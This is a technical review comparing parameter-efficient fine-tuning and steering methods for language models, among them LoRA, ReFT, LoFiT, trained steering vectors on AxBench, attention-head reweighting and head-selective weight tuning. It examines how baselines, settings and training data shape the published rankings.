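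LoFiT can therefore work well on Qwen2.5-7B, even though it lowered all eight commonsense scores on that model family in Lai and colleagues' test. But the new runs used a single seed and up to 15,000 training items, 75 times as many as Lai and colleagues used, and they compared LoFiT with LoReFT, not LoRA. The *REAL* rerun on TruthfulQA had no LoRA baseline either. None of these reruns is a direct test, which would tune LoFiT, JoLA and LoRA separately for each task on the same few hundred examples and repeat this with several random samples.

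## Why ReFT ranks differently from study to study

The paper that introduced ReFT found it well ahead of LoRA on commonsense questions. Yin and colleagues then found it the weakest of the trained methods, while Lai and colleagues found it far ahead of LoFiT and close to LoRA. These rankings differ partly because the other methods' scores changed more than ReFT's did, and partly because ReFT edits only a few prompt tokens, which suits some tasks much better than others.

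### The original comparison

*ReFT* (2024) covered four kinds of task. The researchers trained LLaMA models on about 170,000 commonsense questions from eight datasets, and separately on about 10,000 arithmetic problems with worked solutions. They also trained Llama 2-7B to follow instructions, and RoBERTa, an older, much smaller model, on the language-understanding benchmark GLUE. The instruction-following score is the percentage of answers GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

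| Task | Model | LoRA | LoReFT | How many times more parameters LoRA trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 80.2 | 27 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 83.3 | 27 |
| | Llama 2-7B | 77.6 | 81.8 | 27 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 | 27 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 42.6 | 27 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 49.6 | 27 |
| Instructions | Llama 2-7B | 81.5 | 85.6 | 32 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | 84.2 | 16 |
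| | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.2 | 16 |

The claim of 15 to 65 times fewer parameters combines results from these experiments. The figure of 15 comes from GLUE, and the figure of 65 comes from a second instruction-following run at half the rank, which still scored 84.1. Full fine-tuning scored 80.9 on instruction following, below LoReFT, but beat both methods on GLUE.

The ReFT researchers ran LoReFT themselves but copied every LoRA score from earlier papers. The commonsense scores came from the paper on DoRA, a LoRA variant, where plain LoRA was the baseline DoRA was meant to improve on. LoReFT leads LoRA by 2.8 to 5.8 points but leads the better DoRA setting by only 1.3 to 2.1, so a stronger LoRA baseline might have closed much of the gap. The copied scores could also be biased in LoRA's favour. The ReFT researchers warn that some earlier work may have tuned directly on test sets, whereas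 they tuned on separate data.

Most of LoReFT's shortfall on arithmetic comes from GSM8K, where it scored 26.0 against LoRA's 37.5 with the 7B model and 38.1 against 47.5 with the 13B. On the other three test sets, it trailed LoRA by an average of about 2 points with the 7B model and led by about 1 with the 13B. That lead depends on AQuA, a five-option multiple-choice test on which both methods scored close to the 20% expected from guessing.

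### How far ReFT moved in the retests

The table below shows each method's score minus LoRA's in the same study, for Llama-family models of similar size.

| Study | Model and tasks | ReFT minus LoRA | LoFiT minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReFT* | Llama 2-7B, commonsense | +4.2 | not tested |
| *ReFT* | LLaMA-7B, arithmetic | −4.3 | not tested |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 2-7B, three main tasks | −2.1 | +1.5 |
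| Yin and colleagues | Llama 2-7B, four other tasks | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Lai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense | −0.6 | −10.4 |
| Lai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | −1.2 | −14.3 |

In both retests, ReFT scores one or two points below LoRA. It looks strong in the second study mainly because LoFiT did so badly there, probably due to LoFiT's own settings. Both retests differ from the original commonsense result, which used hundreds of times more training data and relied on copied LoRA scores.

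ReFT did worse on some other model families. In Yin and colleagues' study, it trailed LoRA by 6.6 points on Gemma-7B. In Lai and colleagues' study, it trailed LoRA by 5.6 points on commonsense tasks with Qwen, though it led by 1.5 on MMLU-Pro with the same model. The original ReFT work mainly explored LLaMA models, so the usual settings may not carry over well.

ReFT's last place in the LoFiT paper also depends on one task, TruthfulQA, which counts twice in the averages. ReFT was the weakest trained method on that task with all three models. On the two reasoning tasks alone, MQuAKE and CLUTRR, the averages over the three models are 83.9 for LoRA, 83.2 for both ReFT and LoFiT, and 82.9 for RED.

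### Editing the prompt and nothing else

LoFiT edits every token, while LoReFT usually edits only a few at the start and end of the prompt. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores depend on the probability of whole sentences. LoFiT acts directly on every word of these answers, but LoReFT can influence the later words only through its edits to the prompt. On MQuAKE and CLUTRR, the answer is short and begins right after the edited tokens. This difference would explain the pattern, although an unsuitable learning rate for preference training could also produce it.

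Lai and colleagues' commonsense tasks suit ReFT even better. They seem to be the eight datasets from the original ReFT comparison, in the same prompt format, where the model only has to write something like "answer3". (The ReFT researchers also removed the passages from BoolQ, following earlier work, which probably explains why Lai and colleagues' template has no place for one.)

The ReFT researchers suggest that ReFT did poorly on arithmetic partly because the solutions are long, and the effect of editing the prompt weakens as the text grows. Two of their own experiments indicate that length alone is unlikely to be the cause. LoReFT did very well at following instructions, which also requires long answers. In a memorization test, a single edit to the last prompt token, with 4,097 trained parameters, made LLaMA-7B reproduce the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without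 an error.

The model had probably seen that book in pretraining, and the same kind of edit could recover at most 128 random tokens. A prompt edit can evidently start a long text that the model already knows how to continue. A worked solution may be harder because each step depends on numbers the model has just written.

Another experiment tested simpler edits on arithmetic, and bears directly on offsets:

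| Edit to the prompt tokens | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| Set the chosen coordinates to fixed values | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| Add a fixed vector | 31.3 | 39.5 |

Adding a fixed vector scores 10 to 11 points lower than LoReFT. This suggests that arithmetic needs edits that vary with the input, at least when the edits stop at the end of the prompt. A head offset is also a fixed vector, so it may have the same limitation. However, the fixed vector used settings chosen for LoReFT and might have done better with its own.

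### Many settings to choose

LoRA users choose a rank and a set of matrices, while ReFT users choose a rank, the layers, how many tokens to edit at each end of the prompt, and whether those tokens share one edit. They also choose ordinary settings such as learning rate, batch size and training length. The ReFT researchers list options for LoReFT that give 604,800 combinations, so they can have tried only a small fraction of them.

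The best settings also differ between variants of ReFT. On the same data, LoReFT did best with edits in every layer, shared across positions, and a batch size of 32. DiReFT, a simpler variant, did best with edits in eight layers, separate edits for each position, and a batch size of 8. The researchers advise starting with all layers and a low rank, such as 4. They found that editing one token was always worse than editing several, but editing too many slowed learning. In their experience, these choices matter much more than the learning rate.

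Training length mattered on some tasks. LoReFT had trained for more passes through the data than the LoRA baselines, so the researchers repeated the LLaMA runs with three passes to match them. With the 7B model, commonsense accuracy fell only slightly, from 80.2 to 79.5. Arithmetic accuracy fell from 42.6 to 39.3, so LoReFT trailed LoRA by 7.6 points instead of 4.3.

ReFT may have done worse in the LoFiT study because it trained too many parameters for so little data. Yin and colleagues' parameter count for Llama 2-7B matches rank 8 in all 32 layers, the setting used in the original ReFT reasoning experiments, but they had only 100 to 350 training examples. When the ReFT researchers adapted a chat model with five examples, they used rank 4 in one layer, which has 64 times fewer parameters. Bao and colleagues found that even rank-1 ReFT could overfit 72 examples on Gemma-2-2B, working on the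 training instructions but not on new ones. But a small dataset doesn't always hurt ReFT, which came close to LoRA with Lai and colleagues' 200 examples.

### AxBench, where training recipes changed the ranking

Larger comparisons of ReFT, LoRA and fixed vectors use a different kind of task. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well each method makes a model bring a given concept, such as "references to rental services", into its answers, whatever the user has asked. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept, half of which showed the concept.

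A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

Averaged over both models, a written prompt asking for the concept scored 0.894, LoReFT 0.741 and LoRA 0.615. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but Wu and colleagues had the resources to test it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. On that model, LoReFT averaged 0.712 and LoRA 0.639. ReFT-r1, a rank-1 variant that learns to detect a concept as well as produce it, averaged 0.543 over both models. A plain trained vector, added at every token of one layer, scored lowest of the 12 methods, at 0.026.

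LoRA was probably set up poorly, since it changed only the attention output matrix in four layers. The ReFT researchers, several of whom also worked on AxBench, had noted a year earlier that previous work found attention-only LoRA to be suboptimal. LoReFT edited the same four layers, which makes the comparison more consistent but doesn't show how well LoRA can perform.

The trained vector's score did not stay near zero in later work. The table below shows its scores in two later papers, using one layer of each model. Except where noted in the row, the vectors apply to every token, while LoReFT edits only prompt tokens.

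| Method | First reported | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | January 2025 | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | January 2025 | 0.701 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | January 2025 | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Vector, trained at a fixed strength | January 2025 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Vector, trained at random strengths | May 2025 | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Same, with preference training | May 2025 | 0.756 | 0.892 |
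| Vector, learned strength | May 2026 | 0.736 | 0.821 |
| Same, four prompt tokens only | May 2026 | 0.758 | 0.859 |
| Same, with preference training | May 2026 | 0.803 | 0.905 |

The methods in the vector rows all make the same edit, h′ = h + αv, where v is a constant vector and α is its strength. On the larger model, a better way of training the vector raised the score from 0.024, the lowest in the original study, to 0.821, above every method in that study except the written prompt. If the comparison had stopped in January 2025, it would have looked like strong evidence that a constant vector can't do this task.

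In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced two of the changes. They drew a random strength at each training step instead of always using 1. They also trained on pairs of answers, rewarding the model for preferring the one with the concept. Unlike the preference method in the LoFiT study, theirs doesn't keep the model close to its original behaviour, because the original model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Preference training beat ordinary training for vectors, LoRA and LoReFT on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

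Bao and colleagues trained the strength together with the vector. In one training step, the edit αv changes by

Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

They asked how to keep all three terms from vanishing or exploding as the model's width n grows. With the Adam optimizer, this depends on the learning rates and starting sizes. In their recipe, the entries of v start near 1/√n and α starts at some multiple of √n (√n is 64 for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers). The learning rate for α is then much larger than the one for v. Because α is so large, a small step in v noticeably changes the edit.

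The 2026 vectors beat LoReFT on both models, even though LoReFT can make any change a fixed vector can at the tokens it edits. But Bao and colleagues copied their LoReFT scores from January 2025, and those scores were obtained without the newer training methods. The original ReFT paper likewise compared LoReFT with LoRA scores copied from earlier work.

Better selection has also raised the scores of sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, each of which can be turned up or down. They averaged 0.165 in the first AxBench results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's LoRA score.

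### What a fair comparison would hold equal

At a minimum, a comparison should give every method the same training examples, objective and rule for choosing settings on validation data. It should not copy a baseline's scores from a paper with a different setup. *ReFT* calls for benchmarks that require tuning with matched computing time and without the test set.

Matching tuning time is hard because twenty trials cover a good part of LoRA's usual options but very little of ReFT's. A practical solution is to report the best validated score after, say, 5, 20 and 100 trials, which would distinguish a method that works at once from one that needs a long search. Training length needs a separate check because LoReFT's arithmetic scores were still improving after three passes through the training data.

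A fair comparison doesn't require equal parameter counts, because training fewer parameters is part of the benefit of these methods. Matching the edited tokens matters more. LoFiT and LoReFT differ in both the kind of edit and which tokens they edit, so comparing them directly doesn't show which difference affected the results. Testing LoFiT's offsets on the prompt alone and LoReFT on every token would separate the two effects.

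Bao and colleagues ran half of this experiment for fixed vectors in the residual stream. They used ten concepts per model and report the best AxBench score from a grid of settings:

| Tokens edited | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, including generated ones | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First four of the prompt | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
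| Last four | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| First four and last four | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

With four edited tokens, the choice of positions changed the score by up to 0.22. Editing the whole prompt put the concept into the most answers but made the answers worse overall. The test covered only ten concepts, and picking the best setting from a grid inflates every score, but editing the first two and last two tokens together scored highest on all three models. A ReFT baseline with badly chosen positions could easily lose several places in a ranking.

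### What prompt-only editing saves and costs

Editing only a few prompt tokens instead of every token saves very little computation. With a 20-token prompt and a 128-token answer, editing four prompt tokens takes 1/37 of the computation needed to edit all 148 tokens. But Bao and colleagues calculate that even adding a vector at every token increases Llama 2-7B's computation by only about 0.00003%. LoReFT needs somewhat more computation for each edited token. The ReFT researchers measured about 0.05 seconds of extra time when LLaMA-7B generated 256 tokens with edits in ten layers.

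The model also keeps more of its other abilities, which is a much larger benefit. Bao and colleagues tested models on a short version of GSM8K while a vector pushed them to mention an unrelated concept. They trained these vectors in the ordinary way, without preference pairs.

| Model | No steering | Vector at every token | Vector at four prompt tokens | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0 | 10.7 | 50.5 | 61.0 |
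| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0 | 8.6 | 68.4 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0 | 6.6 | 78.2 | 93.4 |

Editing every token nearly eliminated the models' ability to do arithmetic. Editing only four prompt tokens did much less damage, though still more than asking for the concept in words. The difference between the two kinds of editing was smaller on a short version of MMLU, where Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 74.0 to 54.2 with the vector applied at every token and to 55.4 with the prompt-only vector.

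The drawback is weaker control over the output in some conditions. On the GSM8K prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, the prompt-only vector was worse at steering the two Gemma models (0.49 against 0.64 on the 9B model) but better at steering Qwen2.5-32B (1.04 against 0.75). When the prompt included an instruction to avoid the concept, full-strength vectors at every token were the best at overriding it.

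LoFiT also edits every token, but these losses don't carry over to it directly. Its offsets push towards the right answer to a task rather than an irrelevant topic, and Llama 2-7B-Chat kept its MMLU score after LoFiT training on TruthfulQA. However, MMLU only requires choosing among four options. Yin and colleagues' tests outside the training task included no long calculations, where editing every token did the most harm on AxBench's concepts.

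## One number per head with 10 to 100 examples

Most of the comparisons so far used at least 100 training examples per task. Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) started from ten. Their method, Attention Head Reweighting (AHR), trains a single number for each head, an even smaller edit than LoFiT's. On text classification, AHR clearly beats LoRA with ten examples and is level or slightly behind with 100. They attribute the lead at ten examples to overfitting by methods with more parameters. Their appendix suggests that much of the lead comes from LoRA runs that failed outright.

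### One multiplier per head, trained in context

AHR scales each head by a single multiplier, 1 + β. It trains only the β values, starting from zero, with a penalty that keeps them small. As with other head-scaling methods, the multipliers merge into the weights after training.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so AHR trains 1,152 numbers, one per head. The LoRA baseline trains a rank-1 correction to the query and value matrices of every layer, which takes 479,232 numbers. That is very small for LoRA, but it is still 416 times as many numbers as AHR trains.

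Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. AHR is meant to strengthen that ability instead of replacing it, so each training input contains ten labelled examples. Oikarinen and colleagues credit this method, called in-context fine-tuning, to *You Only Fine-tune Once* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, every answer in the sequence is a training target, so a single pass through the text trains the model to respond after seeing no examples, one example, and so on. He and colleagues trained one model on 30 datasets and then adapted it to 14 new ones by prompting alone, whereas AHR trains a separate set of multipliers for each task.

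Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, also trained separately for each task, and measured how much the in-context format helps. They used 23 reasoning tasks from Big-Bench Hard, with 30 examples each. Gemma-2-9B averaged 57.1% with examples in the prompt and no training, 52.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 68.7% after in-context fine-tuning. Most of the benefit came from the first example in the context, and examples after about the fifth added little.

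### The learning curve

Oikarinen and colleagues used six classification datasets: SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews), AG News (news topics), Emotion (six emotions), Web (phishing or legitimate links), ToxiGen (toxic or benign statements) and Jailbreak (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). They tested four models, from GPT2-XL (2019) to Qwen3-8B, and averaged each score over ten random seeds. They chose settings by cross-validation within the small training sample, so no method benefited from extra labelled data.

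The table shows accuracy averaged over all 24 combinations of model and dataset. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that reallocates rank among matrices during training.

| Training examples | AHR | LoRA | AdaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.95 | 68.27 | 71.22 |
| 15 | 76.65 | 71.38 | 74.69 |
| 20 | 77.69 | 73.62 | 75.55 |
| 30 | 79.83 | 77.32 | 77.47 |
| 50 | 81.34 | 80.70 | about 80 |
| 100 | 82.68 | 83.05 | 82.70 |

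If the ± figures in the appendix are standard errors over seeds, the average gap between AHR and LoRA is uncertain by about 1.3 points at ten examples, 0.5 at 50 and 0.3 at 100. AHR's lead at ten examples is therefore reliable. At 50 and 100 examples the methods are too close to rank, so the crossover could lie anywhere between those two sizes or a little beyond them.

### Where the lead comes from

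AHR's lead over LoRA is very uneven across the datasets:

| Dataset | AHR minus LoRA, 10 examples | 30 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | +15.8 | +3.5 | −1.2 |
| Web | +12.6 | +5.2 | −0.7 |
| Jailbreak | +10.1 | +4.4 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Emotion | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| AG News | −1.7 | +1.6 | +0.8 |

With ten examples, phishing, toxicity and jailbreak detection account for 96% of the lead over LoRA. LoRA is ahead on news topics, and the two methods are nearly tied on emotions, where AdaLoRA beats both by more than two points.

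AHR's lead also comes mostly from a few models. In nine of the 24 combinations, LoRA's ± figure is above five points, so its results varied greatly between seeds. These nine account for 92% of AHR's total lead, and in the other 15 AHR is ahead by less than a point on average.

The most extreme case is Qwen3-8B on ToxiGen, where LoRA scores 37.8% and AHR 82.9%. GPT2-XL with prompting alone scores 61% on this dataset with almost no variation between seeds, which suggests that it always chose the more common label. Always choosing the less common label would then score 39%, which is still better than LoRA. Some of the LoRA-tuned models must therefore have given no usable label or swapped the two labels.

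The untuned models are a useful check, because they show how much each method gained from training on the ten examples instead of just reading them:

| Model | Ten examples in the prompt, no training | AHR | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.5 | 63.7 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.3 | 74.7 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 81.8 | 70.2 |

AHR helps the two weaker models considerably. On the two stronger ones, it does slightly worse than no training, and LoRA does worse still. With ten examples and a capable model, putting the examples in the prompt without training the model is the sensible choice among these options. Even with 100 examples, AHR beats prompting by only about half a point on Qwen3-8B, although prompting then requires the model to process a much longer input for every request.

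### Overfitting or failed training

Overfitting would explain why LoRA falls behind on the smallest samples and catches up later, and it might also explain LoFiT's similar learning curve. The result for IA³, another baseline, is consistent with this explanation. IA³ also trains only multipliers, but it has about half a million of them in an 8-billion-parameter model, and with ten examples it scores 67.9, even lower than LoRA.

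But an overfitted model would normally still answer with one of the labels, though often the wrong one. Scores below those of a constant answer look more like the result of unstable training, which a slightly too high learning rate can cause in LoRA. In one experiment in *Learning Rate Matters*, Gemma-3-1B trained on 100,000 mathematics examples, far too many for this kind of memorization. LoRA reached 20.5% accuracy at its best learning rate, 13.3% at about three times that rate, and zero at ten times.

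With ten examples, cross-validation does little to prevent such failures. Accuracy can only move in steps of ten points, so a safe learning rate and a risky one may get the same score. AHR may work across a wider range of learning rates. That would help someone with ten examples, but the advantage would come more from stability than from resistance to memorizing.

Bornschein and colleagues provide the best outside evidence against blaming the number of parameters. Training all of Gemma-2-9B's weights in context on 30 examples gave 68.8%, compared with 67.6% for LoRA. With 150 examples, the scores were 78.7% and 78.9%. If more parameters meant more harmful overfitting, full fine-tuning should have lost clearly at the smaller size. (It did in ordinary fine-tuning, without examples in the context, where it scored 52.8% and LoRA 59.1%. So the number of parameters can matter, but the in-context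 format seems to remove most of the problem.)

They also chose settings differently, using prequential evaluation, which takes the examples one at a time. The model predicts each new example's answer, which counts towards the score for that setting, and then trains on the example. Every example is thus used for both validation and training. With 30 examples, though, choosing settings separately for each task scored 68.8%, no better than the 69.1% from using one fixed setting for all 23 tasks. The fixed setting was picked with the help of test data, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the result suggests that a cautious default might have prevented many of LoRA's failures.

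It is still unclear what happens at ten examples, where AHR's lead is largest. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on some of their datasets and left it out because it did worse, which agrees with the overfitting account but conflicts with the results on Gemma-2. Accuracy on the training examples would help separate the explanations, because a LoRA that overfitted would label all ten correctly, while one whose training had collapsed would not.

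### When one multiplier per head is too little

The other reason is that AHR runs out of capacity as the data grows. LoRA leads in six of the 24 combinations with ten examples and in 17 with 100. Oikarinen and colleagues report that other methods outperform AHR from about 300 examples on.

GPT2-XL on ToxiGen is an example of this limit. AHR's accuracy stays between 58.7% and 61.2% at every sample size, no better than always predicting the most common label. With 100 examples, LoRA reaches 62.2% and AdaLoRA 64.2%. Changing β can't help AHR if none of the heads in this old model represent toxicity well.

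Results for other head methods are also loosely consistent with this. LoFiT and JoLA train far more numbers per head, and both kept up with LoRA at 300 or more examples in the studies that introduced them. The tasks and baselines differ too much for this to count as a test.

How much one number per head can do also depends on what the number controls. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, present a method called SITE that likewise trains one number per head, α, but uses it to mix two vectors:

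z′ = (1 − α)z + αt

Here z is the head's output without examples in the prompt, and t is its average output at the end of 50 prompts that each contain ten worked examples. With α at 0 the head is unchanged, and with α at 1 it behaves as if the prompt had contained the examples. AHR can only change z's length, while SITE can also change its direction. SITE makes the edit once, at the last token of the prompt.

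On Llama-3.1-8B, SITE trains 1,024 numbers and LoRA 3.4 million:

| Benchmark | Ten examples in the prompt | SITE | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 short generation tasks | 76.8 | 90.0 | 86.8 |
| ANLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 44.0 | 47.3 | 45.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.5 | 38.8 | 41.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 47.2 | 58.0 | 60.4 |

SITE and LoRA have practically equal averages, at 58.5 each, in a comparison that goes beyond classification. LoRA leads by more than two points on the two benchmarks that need specialist knowledge or longer reasoning. The parameter count somewhat understates what SITE uses, because it leaves out the 131,072 numbers in the stored vectors t. These vectors are computed from the prompts without training, but SITE needs them because the 1,024 trained numbers are used to mix them in.

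### Which heads change

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how many heads AHR needs to change, using Llama-3.2-1B and the phishing dataset. They replaced the usual penalty with an L1 penalty, which LoFiT uses to select heads. With 100 training examples, changing one of the 512 heads improved accuracy by about 2 points, and changing five improved it by about 4. The untuned model scores 70.9% with ten examples in the prompt and full AHR reaches 84.0%, so five heads account for roughly a third of the gain. Accuracy generally kept rising as more heads changed, although training on small samples required some penalty.

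They then looked at which heads had changed most on four of the datasets. Two heads in layer 15, the last layer if the count starts at zero, received large positive weights on all four. Switching both off by hand lowered average accuracy from 70.7% to 66.8%, and doubling their output raised it to 71.7%. These heads apparently help the model learn from examples across tasks. But the full set of trained multipliers raises the same average to 81.4%, so strengthening these two heads accounts for less than a tenth of AHR's gain.

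Most of the other heads changed on only one dataset. One in layer 14 became much stronger only on the phishing dataset, where it attends to the word "Phishing" among the labels in the prompt. On other datasets its attention has no clear pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues think it specializes in detecting phishing. But the head attends to this word whatever the correct label is, so strengthening it might only make the model more likely to answer "Phishing", which would help if the untuned model chose that label too rarely. Changing this head alone and counting false positives and false negatives separately would show whether it helps detect phishing or only makes that answer more likely.

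Training on phishing links with AHR did not harm the model's results on film reviews, news topics and emotions. With 30 examples, AHR slightly improved them, while most of the other methods made them worse. All three are classification tasks, so these results are weak evidence about whether AHR preserves other abilities, such as arithmetic or open-ended writing.

The study as a whole is also narrow in scope. In early trials, AHR worked better on tasks with simple outputs than on those that need fine control over the text. The study doesn't compare AHR with LoFiT or JoLA, so there is no direct evidence on whether one multiplier per head beats an offset at ten examples.

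AHR's training format may itself make the model worse at using closely related examples in the prompt. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with examples in context for translation and for turning questions into database queries. When they chose the training examples at random, as AHR does, the models gradually lost the ability to use a closely related example. Given one in the prompt, they did worse than models fine-tuned with no context. Mixing random and closely related examples during training fixed this. AHR may be less affected because it leaves most of the model unchanged and strengthens heads that help with in-context learning. But the problem would matter for a phishing filter, because its users would want to add each new attack to the prompt so that the model could recognize similar ones.

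## Arithmetic and visual tasks: updating the weights of selected heads

AHR can strengthen or weaken a head's output but can't change what the head computes. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, retrained all the weights in 32 of Llama 2-7B's 1,024 heads, choosing those that most affected its answers to simple sums. The tuned model matched full fine-tuning on mathematics and kept its scores on unrelated tasks. The study has no LoRA baseline and no comparison with training randomly chosen heads. Later work includes both, though on other models and tasks.

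### Finding the arithmetic heads

Zhang and colleagues wrote matched pairs of prompts. One prompt requires a calculation, such as "42 plus 34 is equal to". Its partner has the same form but no calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They used a technique known as path patching:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the first prompt again, but give one head its stored output from the second. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs and let the feed-forward blocks respond.
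3. Measure how far the score of the correct answer falls.

Fewer than 5% of the heads had much effect, and most of those were in layers 12 to 17 of 32. Swapping the output of a single head in layer 12 lowered the correct answer's score by 14%. Some of these heads attend mainly to the numbers in the prompt, and others to the operator, such as "plus".

Zhang and colleagues then disabled the key heads by replacing their outputs with averages from the prompts without a calculation. Accuracy on the sums fell by about 70%, while disabling random heads lowered it by about 2% at most. The score on the humanities part of MMLU fell only from 42.9 to 42.6. The model needs these heads for arithmetic, but they aren't necessarily the best heads to train.

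### Thirty-two heads against the whole model

Zhang and colleagues trained the query, key, value and output weights of the top 32 heads on the combined training data of four mathematics datasets. They also ran full fine-tuning with the same data and settings. AddSub and SingleEq, like SVAMP, contain short word problems. The question-answering sets MMLU and CSQA test abilities outside the training task.

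| Model | Training | GSM8K | AddSub | SingleEq | SVAMP | Average of these four | MMLU | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | untuned | 14.6 | 30.5 | 65.4 | 34.7 | 36.3 | 46.0 | 59.8 |
| | full fine-tuning | 24.6 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 40.5 | 54.0 |
| | 32 heads | 27.4 | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 46.4 | 59.6 |
| Llama 2-13B | untuned | 28.7 | 33.7 | 76.6 | 45.7 | 46.2 | 54.8 | 67.3 |
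| | full fine-tuning | 44.6 | 62.2 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
| | 32 heads | 46.3 | 61.1 | 82.2 | 66.6 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 67.2 |

Tuning 32 heads beats full fine-tuning by 1.7 points on average with both models, though it loses on AddSub. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each of its scores has a standard error of more than a point, and the mathematics results are close to a tie. The difference is clearer outside mathematics, where full fine-tuning lost about 5 points on MMLU and CSQA, while tuning 32 heads changed neither score by more than half a point.

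Training was also faster, at 50 samples per second instead of 15 on the 7B model and 34 instead of 8 on the 13B. Only the selected weights need gradients, and backpropagation can stop at the lowest layer that contains a selected head. LoRA also avoids computing gradients for most of the weights, so it would probably share much of this speedup.

The number of trained heads mattered surprisingly little on Llama 2-7B:

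| What training changes | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads | 17 million | 25.4 | 45.1 | 58 |
| 16 heads | 33 million | 26.5 | 45.8 | 52 |
| 32 heads | 67 million | 27.4 | 46.4 | 50 |
| 48 heads | 101 million | 27.4 | 46.4 | 46 |
| 64 heads | 134 million | 27.3 | 45.5 | 40 |
| 32 heads and 3 feed-forward blocks | 473 million | 28.0 | 45.2 | 31 |
| 32 heads and all feed-forward blocks | 4.4 billion | 29.2 | 43.9 | 19 |
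| Everything | 6.7 billion | 24.6 | 40.5 | 15 |

Updating eight heads does about as well on GSM8K as updating the whole model, and going from 8 to 64 heads adds only 2 points. MMLU scores fall steadily as more feed-forward blocks are trained, which suggests that the drop depends at least partly on how many weights change.

The last two rows raise doubts about the full fine-tuning baseline. Training two-thirds of the model gave a GSM8K score 4.6 points higher than training all of it, and a higher MMLU score. Either training the remaining attention heads lowers the scores, or full fine-tuning needed different settings. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for every run and describe no search for a better one. They also multiplied the gradients of the selected heads to make up for the frozen heads in the same layer. The Adam optimizer would cancel most of this scaling, but plain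 gradient descent would turn it into larger steps.

### A different bargain from head offsets

At 16-bit precision, storing offsets for the same 32 heads would take 8 kilobytes, while storing their weights would take 134 megabytes. Tuning head weights therefore loses most of the storage advantage of small edits.

Training a head's weights can redirect its attention, which an offset on its output can't do directly. For example, if a word problem mentions three numbers but the answer depends on only two, new query and key weights could stop the head from attending to the irrelevant number.

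In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) traced which components a model uses for arithmetic, and how strongly those components influence each other, at several points during LoRA training. The connections changed two to three times as much as the set of components. Training seems to change what the components read from each other more than which ones are involved.

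But the 32-head experiment trained all four matrices together, so it doesn't show that redirecting attention caused the gains. Results with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, suggest that changing the values can be enough.

### LoRA on selected heads

Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, present Image-LoRA, which applies low-rank corrections to a few heads. It changes only the value matrices, and only for tokens that come from an image. For such a token, with vector x, a selected head's value v becomes

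v′ = v + s·BₕAx

The rank is 8. All the selected heads in a layer share A, but each has its own Bₕ. The factor s includes a division by the square root of the number of selected heads in the layer, so that layers with many selected heads don't change too much.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers, but groups of seven query heads share their keys and values, so there are only 112 value heads to choose from. Image-LoRA selects 28 of them before the main training:

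1. Attach a rank-1 correction to every head, with the same starting values as in ordinary LoRA.
2. Run the training examples forward and backward once. Score each head by the squared length of the gradient on its Bₕ, which estimates how much a small step there would reduce the loss.
3. Add up the scores in each layer and share out the 28 places in proportion to the square roots of the totals.
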